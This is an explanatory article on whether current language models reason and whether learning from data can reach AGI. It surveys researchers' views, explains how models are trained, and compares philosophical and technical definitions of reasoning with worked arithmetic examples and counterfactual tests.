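# Can current AI systems reason, and can learning from data reach AGI? Why researchers disagree

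## The two questions and the systems they concern

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks people use their intelligence to do, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. Language models have dominated the field for most of the 2020s. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights to improve the outputs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies have built around language models.

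Researchers who look at these same products disagree on two questions. The first is whether the systems reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* roughly defines reasoning as arriving at a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from each other. The second is whether methods that learn from data can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Both terms have several incompatible definitions, and the ones given here are only starting points.

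The reasoning question is about existing systems, while the AGI question is about what a method can eventually produce, so answering one does not answer the other. A machine could reason well about any problem that fits on a page and still be unable to learn a trade over several months. Another could match people at every task by drawing on a very large store of patterns, and a strict critic would still deny that it reasons.

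The AGI question also has a narrow and a wide form, which people often confuse. The narrow question is whether scaling today's language models, with more weights, training data and computation, is enough to reach AGI. The wide question is whether any method that learns from data can reach it, including methods nobody has invented yet.

### Who gives which answers

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes the yes side on both questions. In an April 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of the debate over how far text models can go that "we have definitively answered that question", and that they will reach AGI. He also came close to saying that AI can reason when he credited deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with producing an AI that understands the rules behind its data and can apply them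 in new contexts. The Decoder noted the same month that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, thinks language models alone will not be enough.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, grants that current systems do something like reasoning but doubts that scaling them up further will lead to AGI. On 6 January 2025, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that a system which passes ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", which is more than memorised skill. He added that passing is rather weak evidence of how close the system is to human intelligence. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining has "plateaued on true generalization". He writes of fluid intelligence rather than "reasoning" in these passages, so his yes to whether current systems can reason is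 qualified. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, has similar doubts about scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, answers no to both questions. In his October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society, quoted in R&D World, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators" and described the premise that AGI is close as a trillion-dollar bet resting on a confusion. That February, in Fortune (2025), he had rejected the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that adding data and chips would by themselves lead to AGI. Both times he was addressing the narrow form of the question.

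Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start the company AMI Labs, answers no on reasoning, no to the narrow AGI question and yes to the wide one. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that language models cannot really reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world and cannot predict what their actions will cause. He called it simply false that scaling them up will give human-level intelligence. He does expect human-level systems that learn from video, audio and sensor readings. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in a lecture on 1 April 2026 that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path.

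The exact opposite of Chollet's position would be that language models do not reason but that scaling them will reach AGI anyway. LeCun does not hold this view, but anyone who defines AGI by results alone could consistently hold it.

The Indian newspaper Mint divides the field into two camps, with LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng in one and Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman in the other. This division is a workable guide to who expects AGI soon, but a poor guide to their reasons. A person can have different doubts: that AGI will arrive soon, that language models can reach it, or that any system can reach it by learning from data.

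### How developers make a current system

A small word problem is enough to follow the process:

*A baker fills 7 boxes with 12 rolls each and sells 30 of the rolls. How many rolls are left?*

The answer is 7 × 12 − 30 = 54.

Work on a language model begins with pretraining. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token which really comes next gets a higher one. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, and with θ standing for the weights, training lowers the loss

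L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose a worksheet in the training text has the baker's problem followed by "Answer: 54". If the network gives the token "54" a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it adds only 0.7. Nobody tells the network what multiplication is. It can lower the loss on this worksheet by memorizing the worksheet or by learning an internal procedure for multiplying. Much of the disagreement about reasoning arises because the loss formula treats both the same.

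The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the baker's problem, it may continue with "54" or with a second exercise, because worksheets often list one exercise after another.

Instruction training teaches the base model to answer requests. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and train the model further on these pairs (supervised fine-tuning). Often they also ask people to choose between several replies, and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. After this stage the model will normally answer the problem, rightly or wrongly, instead of going on to write exercise 2.

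Next comes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model produces many attempts at the baker's problem. In the simplest version a checker looks at the final number, gives a reward of 1 for 54 and 0 for anything else, and the training procedure makes the rewarded texts more probable. With x for the problem, y for an attempt and r(y) for its reward, training raises the average reward

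J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(y).

If 30 of 100 attempts end in 54, the average reward is 0.3, which leaves room to improve. This kind of checker tests only the final answer, so it rewards an attempt that runs "7 × 12 = 84, 84 − 30 = 54" and also one that runs "7 × 12 = 74, 74 − 20 = 54", even though the second reaches 54 only because two mistakes cancel out.

Accounts differ slightly on the order of these stages. Brockman puts reinforcement learning right after pretraining, followed by a final round of work on behaviour and usability, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts everything after pretraining as post-training. Developers publish few details, and the sequence here is simplified.

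After training, how well a model does on a given problem still depends on how people run it. It may write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model working out 7 × 12 − 30 has already written "7 × 12 = 84", it only has to compute 84 − 30. Quanta Magazine recounts that researchers found in 2022 that language models gave better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when the request contained worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Developers have trained reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write such text without this prompting.

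Calling a system a "reasoning model" does not settle whether it reasons. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar point in 1976, when he complained about colleagues who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to show. The public also often sees only a summary of a model's chain of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not release the raw text.

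Longer chains take more computation when the model answers, but developers have found that the extra computation often improves the answers. A model can use a longer chain to check its result backwards (54 + 30 = 84, and 84 ÷ 12 = 7) or to try a second method. The people running the model can also give it the same problem twenty times and take the most common answer. These techniques all leave the model's weights unchanged.

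Finally there is the harness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding. It is the software around the model that passes it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. If the harness includes a calculator, the model can write a request to evaluate 7*12-30, the harness runs the calculation and puts 54 into the model's input, and the model reports it. Brockman told Kantrowitz that progress is "no longer just about the model" and that the harness now matters too. This complicates the reasoning question, because a right answer obtained with a calculator doesn't show that the model itself can multiply, though turning a story about rolls into the correct calculation may be the more interesting ability.

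### Benchmarks and generalisation

Most claims about what these systems can do rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a thousand word problems scored by the share a system gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems with each other and over time. However, a score may not measure the property in the benchmark's name, a problem that psychologists call a lack of construct validity. And if the baker's problem, or a close copy, was in the training data, a system may have only recalled the correct answer, 54. Researchers call this contamination, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the reasons why common tests give limited insight into how systems perform in practice.

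A system generalises when it gets cases right that were not in its training data. In the minimal, statistical sense, the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. For example, a system trained on similar problems might be asked how many rolls are left if a baker fills 8 boxes with 15 rolls each and sells 43 rolls (the answer is 77). A somewhat harder test adds an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the boxes. A still harder test reverses the problem and asks how many boxes of 12 the baker must fill if she expects to sell 30 rolls and wants 54 left over. The hardest tests use tasks of a kind that no training text contains.

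So a claim that a model generalises is incomplete without an account of how far. Chollet cares about generalisation to problems very unlike those a system has learned from. He compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to places that have none, as The Decoder reports in *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. This distinction is hard to apply to language models, partly because their training data covers so much of what people have written that outsiders can seldom tell whether it already covered a given problem.

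### Data-driven, symbolic and hybrid methods

A method is data-driven if the abilities of the resulting system come mainly from fitting data. The word "mainly" is needed because people always design something by hand, even if only the network's layout and the checker that gives out rewards. Language models are data-driven, and so are the systems that LeCun wants to train on video. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is also data-driven, although much of its data consists of the model's own attempts.

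The older alternative is symbolic AI, in which people write the rules. A symbolic program for the baker's problem might have one rule that turns "N boxes with M each" into a multiplication and another that turns "sells" into a subtraction. It would solve every problem that fits its patterns, and its author could point to the rule behind each step. But it would fail on a problem that used "gives away" instead of "sells" until somebody added a rule for that phrase.

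Hybrids combine the two. A language model turns the story into 7 × 12 − 30, and a hand-written calculator does the sum. AlphaProof Nexus, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, applies the same principle at a much higher level, using a language model and Lean, a program that checks proofs. Hybrids make the wide AGI question hard to judge because both sides can claim the same success. Supporters of learning will credit the model that found the proof, while Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who has a background in planning algorithms, told Quanta Magazine that one straightforward reason the best systems work is the ordinary software that guides and verifies them. Judging by a survey by the AI society AAAI, which The Decoder describes in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, sympathy for symbolic methods extends beyond a few holdouts.

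### Three sources of disagreement

Mint attributes the experts' disagreement to different definitions of intelligence, different scientific intuitions and different philosophical priors. It may be more useful to ask what would settle a particular dispute.

Sometimes researchers disagree about the mechanism by which the systems produce their answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Evidence could in principle settle this disagreement, for instance by showing whether the line "7 × 12 = 84" helps produce the 54.

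Other disputes arise because people use the same word to mean different things. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Their factual claims are compatible, since the models may well do many things they weren't directly trained to do and also need far too much text. A dispute is verbal if it goes away once the parties stop using the contested word. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, does roughly that when he says he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

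People may also understand each other's definitions but disagree about which one matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise she does not know when to trust the system. Bubeck finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do. Clarifying definitions will not settle this disagreement, and experiments can only partly settle it. They can show whether systems that are right for the wrong reasons fail more often on unfamiliar problems, but how much such failures matter depends on what someone wants the system for. For example, they may matter less to a mathematician who can verify the system's proofs with a proof checker than to a doctor.

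Real disputes are usually partly about words and partly about facts. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here. LeCun did not dispute the proof, but replied that there are still no cars that drive themselves under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours. The two men were using one word for different things, Musk for a system's best achievement and LeCun for the breadth of its competence, and each clearly thought his own meaning was the one that mattered. But some of the answers to LeCun were about facts. One reader objected that superhuman self-driving cars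 already carry paying passengers, and another that the 17-year-old had actually had 17 years of training.

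## Definitions of reasoning

The rough definition of reasoning requires a correct conclusion and steps that lead to it. In people the two usually go together, since someone who gets a long sum right has normally worked it out. A language model may produce the right total without working it out, so researchers who ask whether it reasons have to say which requirement they mean.

Rachel Lawrence of Microsoft Research and Jacqueline Maasch of Cornell Tech argue that researchers on generative AI have not clearly converged on a definition of reasoning that tells them what to measure, so nobody can verify that a "reasoning" test measures reasoning. They make this argument in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process* (2026), a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Dictionaries are little help, since Merriam-Webster defines reasoning as the use of reason, and reason partly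 as intelligence. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) goes further and claims that nobody has a satisfactory definition even of human reasoning, although mathematical logic studies the subject rigorously. The paper proposes a general mechanism for chaining steps together, which can run different rules for different kinds of reasoning, such as working out other people's motives. If that is correct, a system could be good at one kind and bad at another. The examples below come mostly from arithmetic and logic, where people agree on what a correct step is.

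### Reliable answers

A definition by result makes no demands on the steps. Stated exactly, a system reasons about a class D of multi-step problems if, for a random problem x from D,

P(the system answers x correctly) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the highest error rate that the person using the definition will accept.

That person has to choose D and ε and say what makes a problem multi-step. Someone who knows the times tables needs one step for 7 × 12, while someone who can only add needs six. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, an earlier version of their paper, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) define a reasoning task as one that the average person, on first meeting it, would have to reason to solve. But a machine may not have to reason to solve such a task, for instance if it has stored the answer.

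Few researchers defend this definition in this bare form. Lawrence and Maasch find it implied in papers that report "strong reasoning performance" on benchmarks without defining reasoning. They reject it because a right answer can also come from memory or a lucky guess.

### Exact rule application

Lawrence and Maasch informally define reasoning as the process of choosing rules and applying them one after another to prior beliefs and current evidence, which updates the beliefs. They use "belief" to mean any intermediate conclusion that the system has produced itself, whereas evidence comes from outside.

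In the formal version, which Lawrence and Maasch's abstract *What is AI Reasoning?* restates, the system's state at step t is a triple

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

of beliefs, evidence and rules. Each step consists of two rule applications. A local rule updates the beliefs, and then a meta rule updates the rules themselves:

Bₜ = r_L(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)
Rₜ = r_M(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ).

For the baker's problem, the evidence is the text of the problem, and the system starts with no beliefs. Suppose its rules include "N boxes with M each hold N × M" and "selling K leaves the total minus K". Applying the first rule produces the belief that the baker packed 84 rolls, and applying the second produces the belief that 54 are left. The meta rule isn't needed here, but it would be if the system worked out from examples that "gives away" behaves like "sells" and added a rule for it. Lawrence and Maasch state explicitly that a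 system may learn its rules from data, so a neural network is not ruled out because nobody wrote its rules.

They then separate validity from soundness. A step is valid if and only if it arises from applying one of the system's current rules to its current state. The application must be exact: "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A valid step can still involve probabilities, because a system can apply a rule for handling them exactly. A step is sound if it is valid and all the beliefs, rules and evidence behind it are also true by some outside standard. If 30 of 84 rolls are sold, a program whose rule for "sells" is addition would take a valid but unsound step by concluding that 84 + 30 = 114 rolls are left.

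This notion of validity is weaker than the one in logic, where an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. Lawrence and Maasch require only that the system follow its own rules, whatever they are. Two people with conflicting moral rules can therefore both reason validly and reach opposite verdicts.

Lawrence and Maasch call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks the internal mechanisms that validity requires. They took the name from the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that acts exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. A perfect reasoning zombie would match a true reasoner in all circumstances. They treat this as purely theoretical, but argue that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist. They do not claim to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them.

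### Adaptive search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, also define reasoning by process, but they look at how the steps depend on the problem. For them reasoning is the search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in its answer, through a chain of intermediate concepts. In their formula the system starts from an input x and passes through states

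s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁).

The procedure chooses each operation fₜ based on the state it has just reached, and it stops at the first step k where a test H(x, sₖ) shows that the goal is met. A procedure that always runs exactly five steps does not qualify, however sophisticated the steps are.

They contrast reasoning with two other ways of getting an answer right. Memorisation is the near-exact reproduction of text the system has seen, and it works only when changes in wording are small. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" can't work it out. Comprehension, in their sense, is association that still works when the text is paraphrased. Asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, a system can pick "populated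 areas" by associating the phrase with "people", without any chain of steps.

Which of these categories a question belongs to can depend on how many similar problems the model has already seen. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to reason about the next problem, while the second may complete a familiar pattern, which they liken to muscle memory. By that standard, a pupil who has done thousands of long divisions may no longer be reasoning when she does another.

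Many definitions of reasoning include search. Lawrence and Maasch cite an AAAI survey in which 44.7% of respondents agreed that reasoning involves a search process. They object that some reasoning involves no search, for example when only one rule applies at every step. They also quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who observed that the same theorem-proving program can be viewed as searching, because it looks for a path to the theorem, or as reasoning, because each new line follows from earlier ones. Nwadike and colleagues' formula partly avoids the objection to search-based definitions. It requires a system's intermediate results to decide what it does next and when it stops, but it doesn't require the system to explore alternatives.

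### Giving and weighing reasons

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) defines reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them, so working through steps is not enough. An argument has premises and a conclusion, and in deduction, his main concern, a proof justifies it by a series of steps that each preserve truth. He concludes that nobody can properly assess a system's reasoning without asking it to explain its output. He examines the explanations by hand and also checks what happens when someone points out an error.

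Philosophers have set a related requirement for what happens in the reasoner's mind. In a 2013 book that Lawrence and Maasch draw on, John Broome describes reasoning as a mental process in which a person follows a rule to operate on the contents of her attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions. Paul Boghossian, in *What Is Inference?* (2014), added that she must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. If someone believes that it is raining, and a blow to the head then causes her to believe that the streets are wet, she has not inferred that they are wet.

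Boghossian's condition can lead to an infinite regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion were another belief that the reasoner had to use as a premise, she would need a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on. Lewis Carroll published a story about this regress in 1895. So the "taking" has to be something other than an extra premise, and philosophers disagree about what it is. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris agrees that reasoning must reflect the reasoner's view of her evidence, but thinks this counts against treating reasoning as rule-following.

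A system might meet Arkoudas's requirement but not Boghossian's if it gives excellent reasons whenever someone asks, but nothing in it corresponds to taking one thing to support another. The reverse is also possible, since a person may see that a conclusion follows without being able to explain why.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that produces the results of reasoning without any of the process. A judge types messages to it for an hour. Because typing speed is limited, only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, and Block supposed that programmers had stored every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line from it.

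Nobody could build this machine. If the keyboard has 100 keys and 10,000 characters can be typed in the hour, there are 100^10,000, or 10^20,000, possible strings, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needed the machine to be conceivable. It would respond as sensibly as a person, yet he thought it would have about as much intelligence as a toaster, since its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence can't simply consist in producing sensible responses.

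If the judge gives the machine the baker's problem, it answers 54. It counts as reasoning under the definition by result, at least for an hour. It also meets Arkoudas's demand for reasons, because a judge who asks "why?" gets a good explanation from the table. It fails Boghossian's condition because nothing in the machine takes 84 − 30 to support 54.

The definitions by process give less clear verdicts than one might expect. The machine doesn't apply the rules of arithmetic, but it does apply the rule "find the matching conversation and type its next line" exactly, so every step is valid by Lawrence and Maasch's definition. In their appendix, they grant that even a program that answers "4" to every question meets the standard of exact rule application, though only vacuously.

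Nwadike and colleagues would presumably call the replies of Block's machine memorisation, but their formula alone does not exclude the machine. If it goes through its table entry by entry and stops at a match, its stopping point depends on the input, and they list looking up a file as an example of search. They have to rely on their requirement that the intermediate states be concepts linking question and answer to exclude it.

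### Adding 4,785 and 2,647

Addition gives more realistic cases. The total here is 7,432, and systems can get it in at least five ways.

A lookup table that stores the sum of every pair of numbers with up to four digits needs 10^8 entries. Extending it to twenty digits would take 10^40 entries. The four-digit table has no entry for 10,000 + 1.

The method taught at school goes column by column. With digits a and b and an incoming carry c, the pupil writes down the last digit of a + b + c and carries the rest:

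5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1
8 + 4 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1
7 + 6 + 1 = 14, write 4, carry 1
4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7.

Two digits and a carry have only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, which are enough to add numbers of any length. The child has memorised many of these, so her method also contains a small lookup table. She has an advantage over the big table because she combines a few stored facts in an order that depends on the problem.

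A calculator applies the rules of addition exactly, as long as the numbers fit on its display. Whether it searches adaptively depends on its design. A circuit that always processes eight digits takes a fixed number of steps, whereas a program for numbers of any length continues until it has processed every digit. Arkoudas regards computation as a form of deduction, because a calculation such as 4,785 + 2,647 = 7,432 derives its result from the definition of addition. But the calculator can't defend the derivation, and by his main definition, defending a derivation matters more than producing it.

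When a language model adds numbers, it can give the total at once or write out the carries first. If it answers at once, only its score on many sums shows whether it adds reliably, and even a good score doesn't show whether it has learned the column rule, found a shortcut or memorized many sums. Nwadike and colleagues argue that such an answer cannot come from adaptive search, because a single pass through the network has a fixed depth. Writing out the carries removes that limit, because the text can grow with the number of digits. But the written carries are evidence of reasoning only if they help produce the total. Because of doubts about whether written steps do this, Quanta Magazine questions whether "reasoning" is the right word.

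The verdicts in this table are applications of the definitions and not rulings by their authors.

| System | Reliable answers | Exact rule application | Adaptive search | Gives reasons when asked | Takes premises to support conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes, for an hour | Yes for lookup, no for arithmetic | No, if states must be linking concepts | Yes, for an hour | No |
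| Table of four-digit sums | Yes, up to four digits | Yes for lookup, no for addition | No, it is memorisation | No | No |
| Calculator | Yes, up to its display | Yes | Depends on the design | No | No |
| Child who carries | Yes, apart from slips | Yes, when she makes no slip | Yes, unless drill has made it automatic | Often | Usually |
| Model answering at once | Depends on its score | Unknown for addition | No | Yes, after the event | Disputed |
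| Model writing out the carries | Depends on its score | On the page, if every line is right | Yes, if the lines help produce the total | Yes | Disputed |

No two of the definitions agree on all six systems. The calculator is a problem for anyone who wants one definition to serve every purpose. It is more reliable and exact than the child, but few people would say that it reasons and she doesn't.

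### The argument from exactness

One common case against language models combines a definition by process with their visible mistakes:

1. A system reasons only if it applies rules exactly.
2. Language models do not apply rules exactly.
3. So language models do not reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Lawrence and Maasch do not draw it, and both premises have problems.

**People also misapply rules.** If the first premise means that a reasoner never misapplies a rule, then no person reasons. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people make mistakes even on very small problems. The epistemology text *Unit 3* describes an experiment by Peter Wason in which four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to choose the cards that would test the claim "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other".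 People tend to choose A and perhaps 2. They overlook the 3, although an A on its back would refute the claim. Nothing on the back of the 2 could refute it.

The first premise could instead apply to each piece of work separately. A child would then be reasoning when she does a sum without a mistake, but not when she makes one. The same would hold for a language model, so the argument could no longer show that models never reason. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about natural intelligence, so they don't need to compare models with people, but anyone who uses their definition to distinguish machines from people does.

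Arkoudas has a better answer, which distinguishes slips in performance from a lack of competence. A careless or tired person promptly corrects a mistake, but someone who keeps making the same elementary mistake under questioning lacks the concept. As evidence, he asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, for a case in which P(x) implies Q(x), Q(a) is false and P(a) is true. No such case can exist, because P(a) and the implication together would make Q(a) true. GPT-4 gave one anyway. Under questioning, it wrote that its example did not work and that there might be none, but then produced a supposed proof that there was one.

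GPT-4 solved none of Arkoudas's 21 problems, and he judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". He chose the problems himself and ran no large test, so his results are better evidence of the kind of mistake GPT-4 makes than of how often it makes them. They are not evidence about much later models. His distinction is still useful because it doesn't demand perfection, and researchers can test whether any system recognises and repairs its mistakes when someone challenges it.

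A program can choose rules at random and still apply each one exactly. Given the baker's numbers, it might add 7 and 12 to get 19, then multiply by 30 and output 570 rolls. Lawrence and Maasch accept that such a process is valid, and that it would still be valid if the rules were deliberately chosen to be unhelpful. They assign the choice of rules to the reasoner, a decision-maker with a goal, and leave it out of their definition of reasoning. They suggest that creativity and intelligence may lie in choosing the rules, while applying them requires rigour.

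This makes the argument less interesting, though it does not refute the first premise, since a necessary condition may be easy to meet. The definition leaves out much of what people admire in a good reasoner, such as seeing which step will help. A critic who denies on this ground that language models reason must also say that a program that always answers "4" does reason.

**Which rules?** The second premise looks obvious when a model gets a sum wrong. Yet the network inside the model multiplies and adds its weights according to fixed rules, and the chip carries these out exactly, down to the rule for rounding. Another rule turns the resulting probabilities into a token. At this level the model has never misapplied a rule, even while it was writing that 1,405 × 1,421 = 1,996,025, as GPT-4 did for Arkoudas. (The correct product is 1,996,505.)

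Lawrence and Maasch's own appendix supports this objection. It treats next-token prediction as an example of valid reasoning and works through a simple case, a model that looks only at the previous word. Such a model estimates the probability of the next word as

p(wₜ | wₜ₋₁) = C(wₜ₋₁ wₜ) / C(wₜ₋₁),

where C counts how often a word or pair of words occurs in the training text. If "twelve" occurs 40 times and "rolls" comes next in 30 of them, the estimate is 0.75. The model then writes the most probable word and repeats the procedure. The opening text is its evidence, the words it has written are its beliefs, and the formulas are its rules.

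Every step is valid because it follows from the formulas, but this doesn't guarantee that the resulting sentence is true, since a true statement may be improbable. According to the appendix, large language models use a more complex version of the same procedure, and their reasoning would be valid even if the final text contained misinformation. So language models do reason under this definition, at least about which word is likely to come next, although the definition was meant to exclude them.

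A defender of the argument can reply that the rules have to be about the problem being solved. If obeying some exact rule at some level were enough, everything would reason, including a broken calculator and the brain of a child who forgets to carry, since both obey the laws of physics exactly. The argument then needs more specific premises, namely that a system reasons about addition only if it applies the rules of addition exactly, and that language models don't apply those rules.

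In this form, the second premise is an empirical claim that may be true of one model and false of another. It may also hold for twenty-digit sums but not three-digit ones, or when the model answers at once but not when it writes out the carries. A wrong total shows that something went wrong in applying the rules of addition, but a right total is much weaker evidence that the model applied them, because several procedures give the same total. To establish that a network adds, researchers would have to find internal states that represent digits and carries and change as the column rule requires. The same correspondence justifies saying that a calculator adds, even though only voltages change inside it.

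The repaired argument also changes the definition of a reasoning zombie. A system is now a zombie only relative to a set of rules that it appears to follow but does not. Block's machine, for example, is a zombie relative to the rules of arithmetic, although it does reason by the rules for using its table.

### Judging by behaviour

The best case for defining reasoning by its results starts from how people judge each other. A teacher finds out whether a pupil can reason by setting problems and looking at the answers. The teacher doesn't inspect the pupil's brain, and nobody could say exactly what to look for there. If behaviour is good enough evidence that a pupil can reason, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a machine.

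*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) adds that people often reason without understanding what they are doing, as when they learn a shortcut and apply it correctly but can't say why it works. On this view, some reasoning is a behaviour that benefits from understanding but doesn't require it, and language models have acquired it by imitation. However, the paper describes reasoning without understanding as brittle and prone to common-sense errors.

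The usual reply is that behaviour on a finite test does not determine behaviour on new cases. The table of four-digit sums and the column method agree on all 10^8 problems in the table, but only the column method can add five-digit numbers. For any list of test questions, however long, one can describe a system that answers all of them correctly and fails on everything else.

This reply applies to people as well, but it matters less for them because the teacher knows that a child can't have memorised 10^8 sums, which would take over three years at one per second, day and night. Twenty correct answers to random four-digit sums are therefore strong evidence that the child has a method, but much weaker evidence that a machine has one if it could have stored the table. Treating the two differently isn't arbitrary, because they differ in how much they could have memorised.

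Someone who defines reasoning by results can accept all this and still not care about process for its own sake. On this view, if D includes sums of every length, the table fails on its results alone, and the mechanism matters only because it helps predict results that nobody has tested yet. Lawrence and Maasch partly agree. They answer "sometimes yes, sometimes no" to the objection that performance matters more than guarantees, and they accept that a reasoning zombie is good enough for some uses. They want real reasoners where a failure caused by rare events, deliberate attacks or unfamiliar cases could do serious harm, as in medicine and policing.

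Predicting a system's performance does not always require a theory of its mechanism. If a system answers all 300 randomly chosen four-digit sums correctly, then its error rate on four-digit sums is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that future problems come from the same source as the test, so it does not apply to five-digit sums.

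## Telling reasoning from recall

A system that gets 300 familiar sums right may have worked them out or memorized the answers. Researchers test this by changing the problems so that memory no longer helps but the method still works. A system that uses the method should score about as well as before, while one that has only memorized answers should do no better than guessing.

Real systems usually combine recall and reasoning. Suppose a system recalls the answers to a share m of the familiar problems and solves the rest by a method that works with probability q. It scores m + (1 − m)q on the familiar problems and q on the changed ones. If those scores are 95% and 60%, m is 0.875, so the system recalled seven-eighths of the familiar answers. But it also has a method that solves 60% of the problems it can't recall, which is easy to overlook if only the 35-point drop is reported.

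The calculation assumes that the changed problems are absent from the training data and are no harder than the originals for a solver who knows the method, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Changed rules and irrelevant details

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built versions of 11 tasks that each drop an assumption that normally holds, and called these versions counterfactual. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses 75 + 48 as an example. Five plus eight is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the solver writes 4 and carries 1. Seven plus four plus the carried 1 is twelve, or one nine and three, which gives 134. A solver who adds in base 10 will answer 123.

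The language models, including GPT-4, still solved a nontrivial share of the changed problems, but they did substantially and consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. This is evidence against both pure recall and a method that works equally well under any rules. The drop may not reflect recall alone, though. People who understand number bases perfectly well would also make more mistakes in base 9, because they have had less practice with it.

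A similar dispute arose over analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had found that language models can solve text-based analogies without worked examples, and two commentaries challenged this finding with puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins x, l, k, w, for instance, "x l k" might change to "x l w", just as "a b c" changes to "a b d" in the usual one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presented evidence that models can generalise to these puzzles too. So a drop on one set of changed problems doesn't show that models will fail on every such set.

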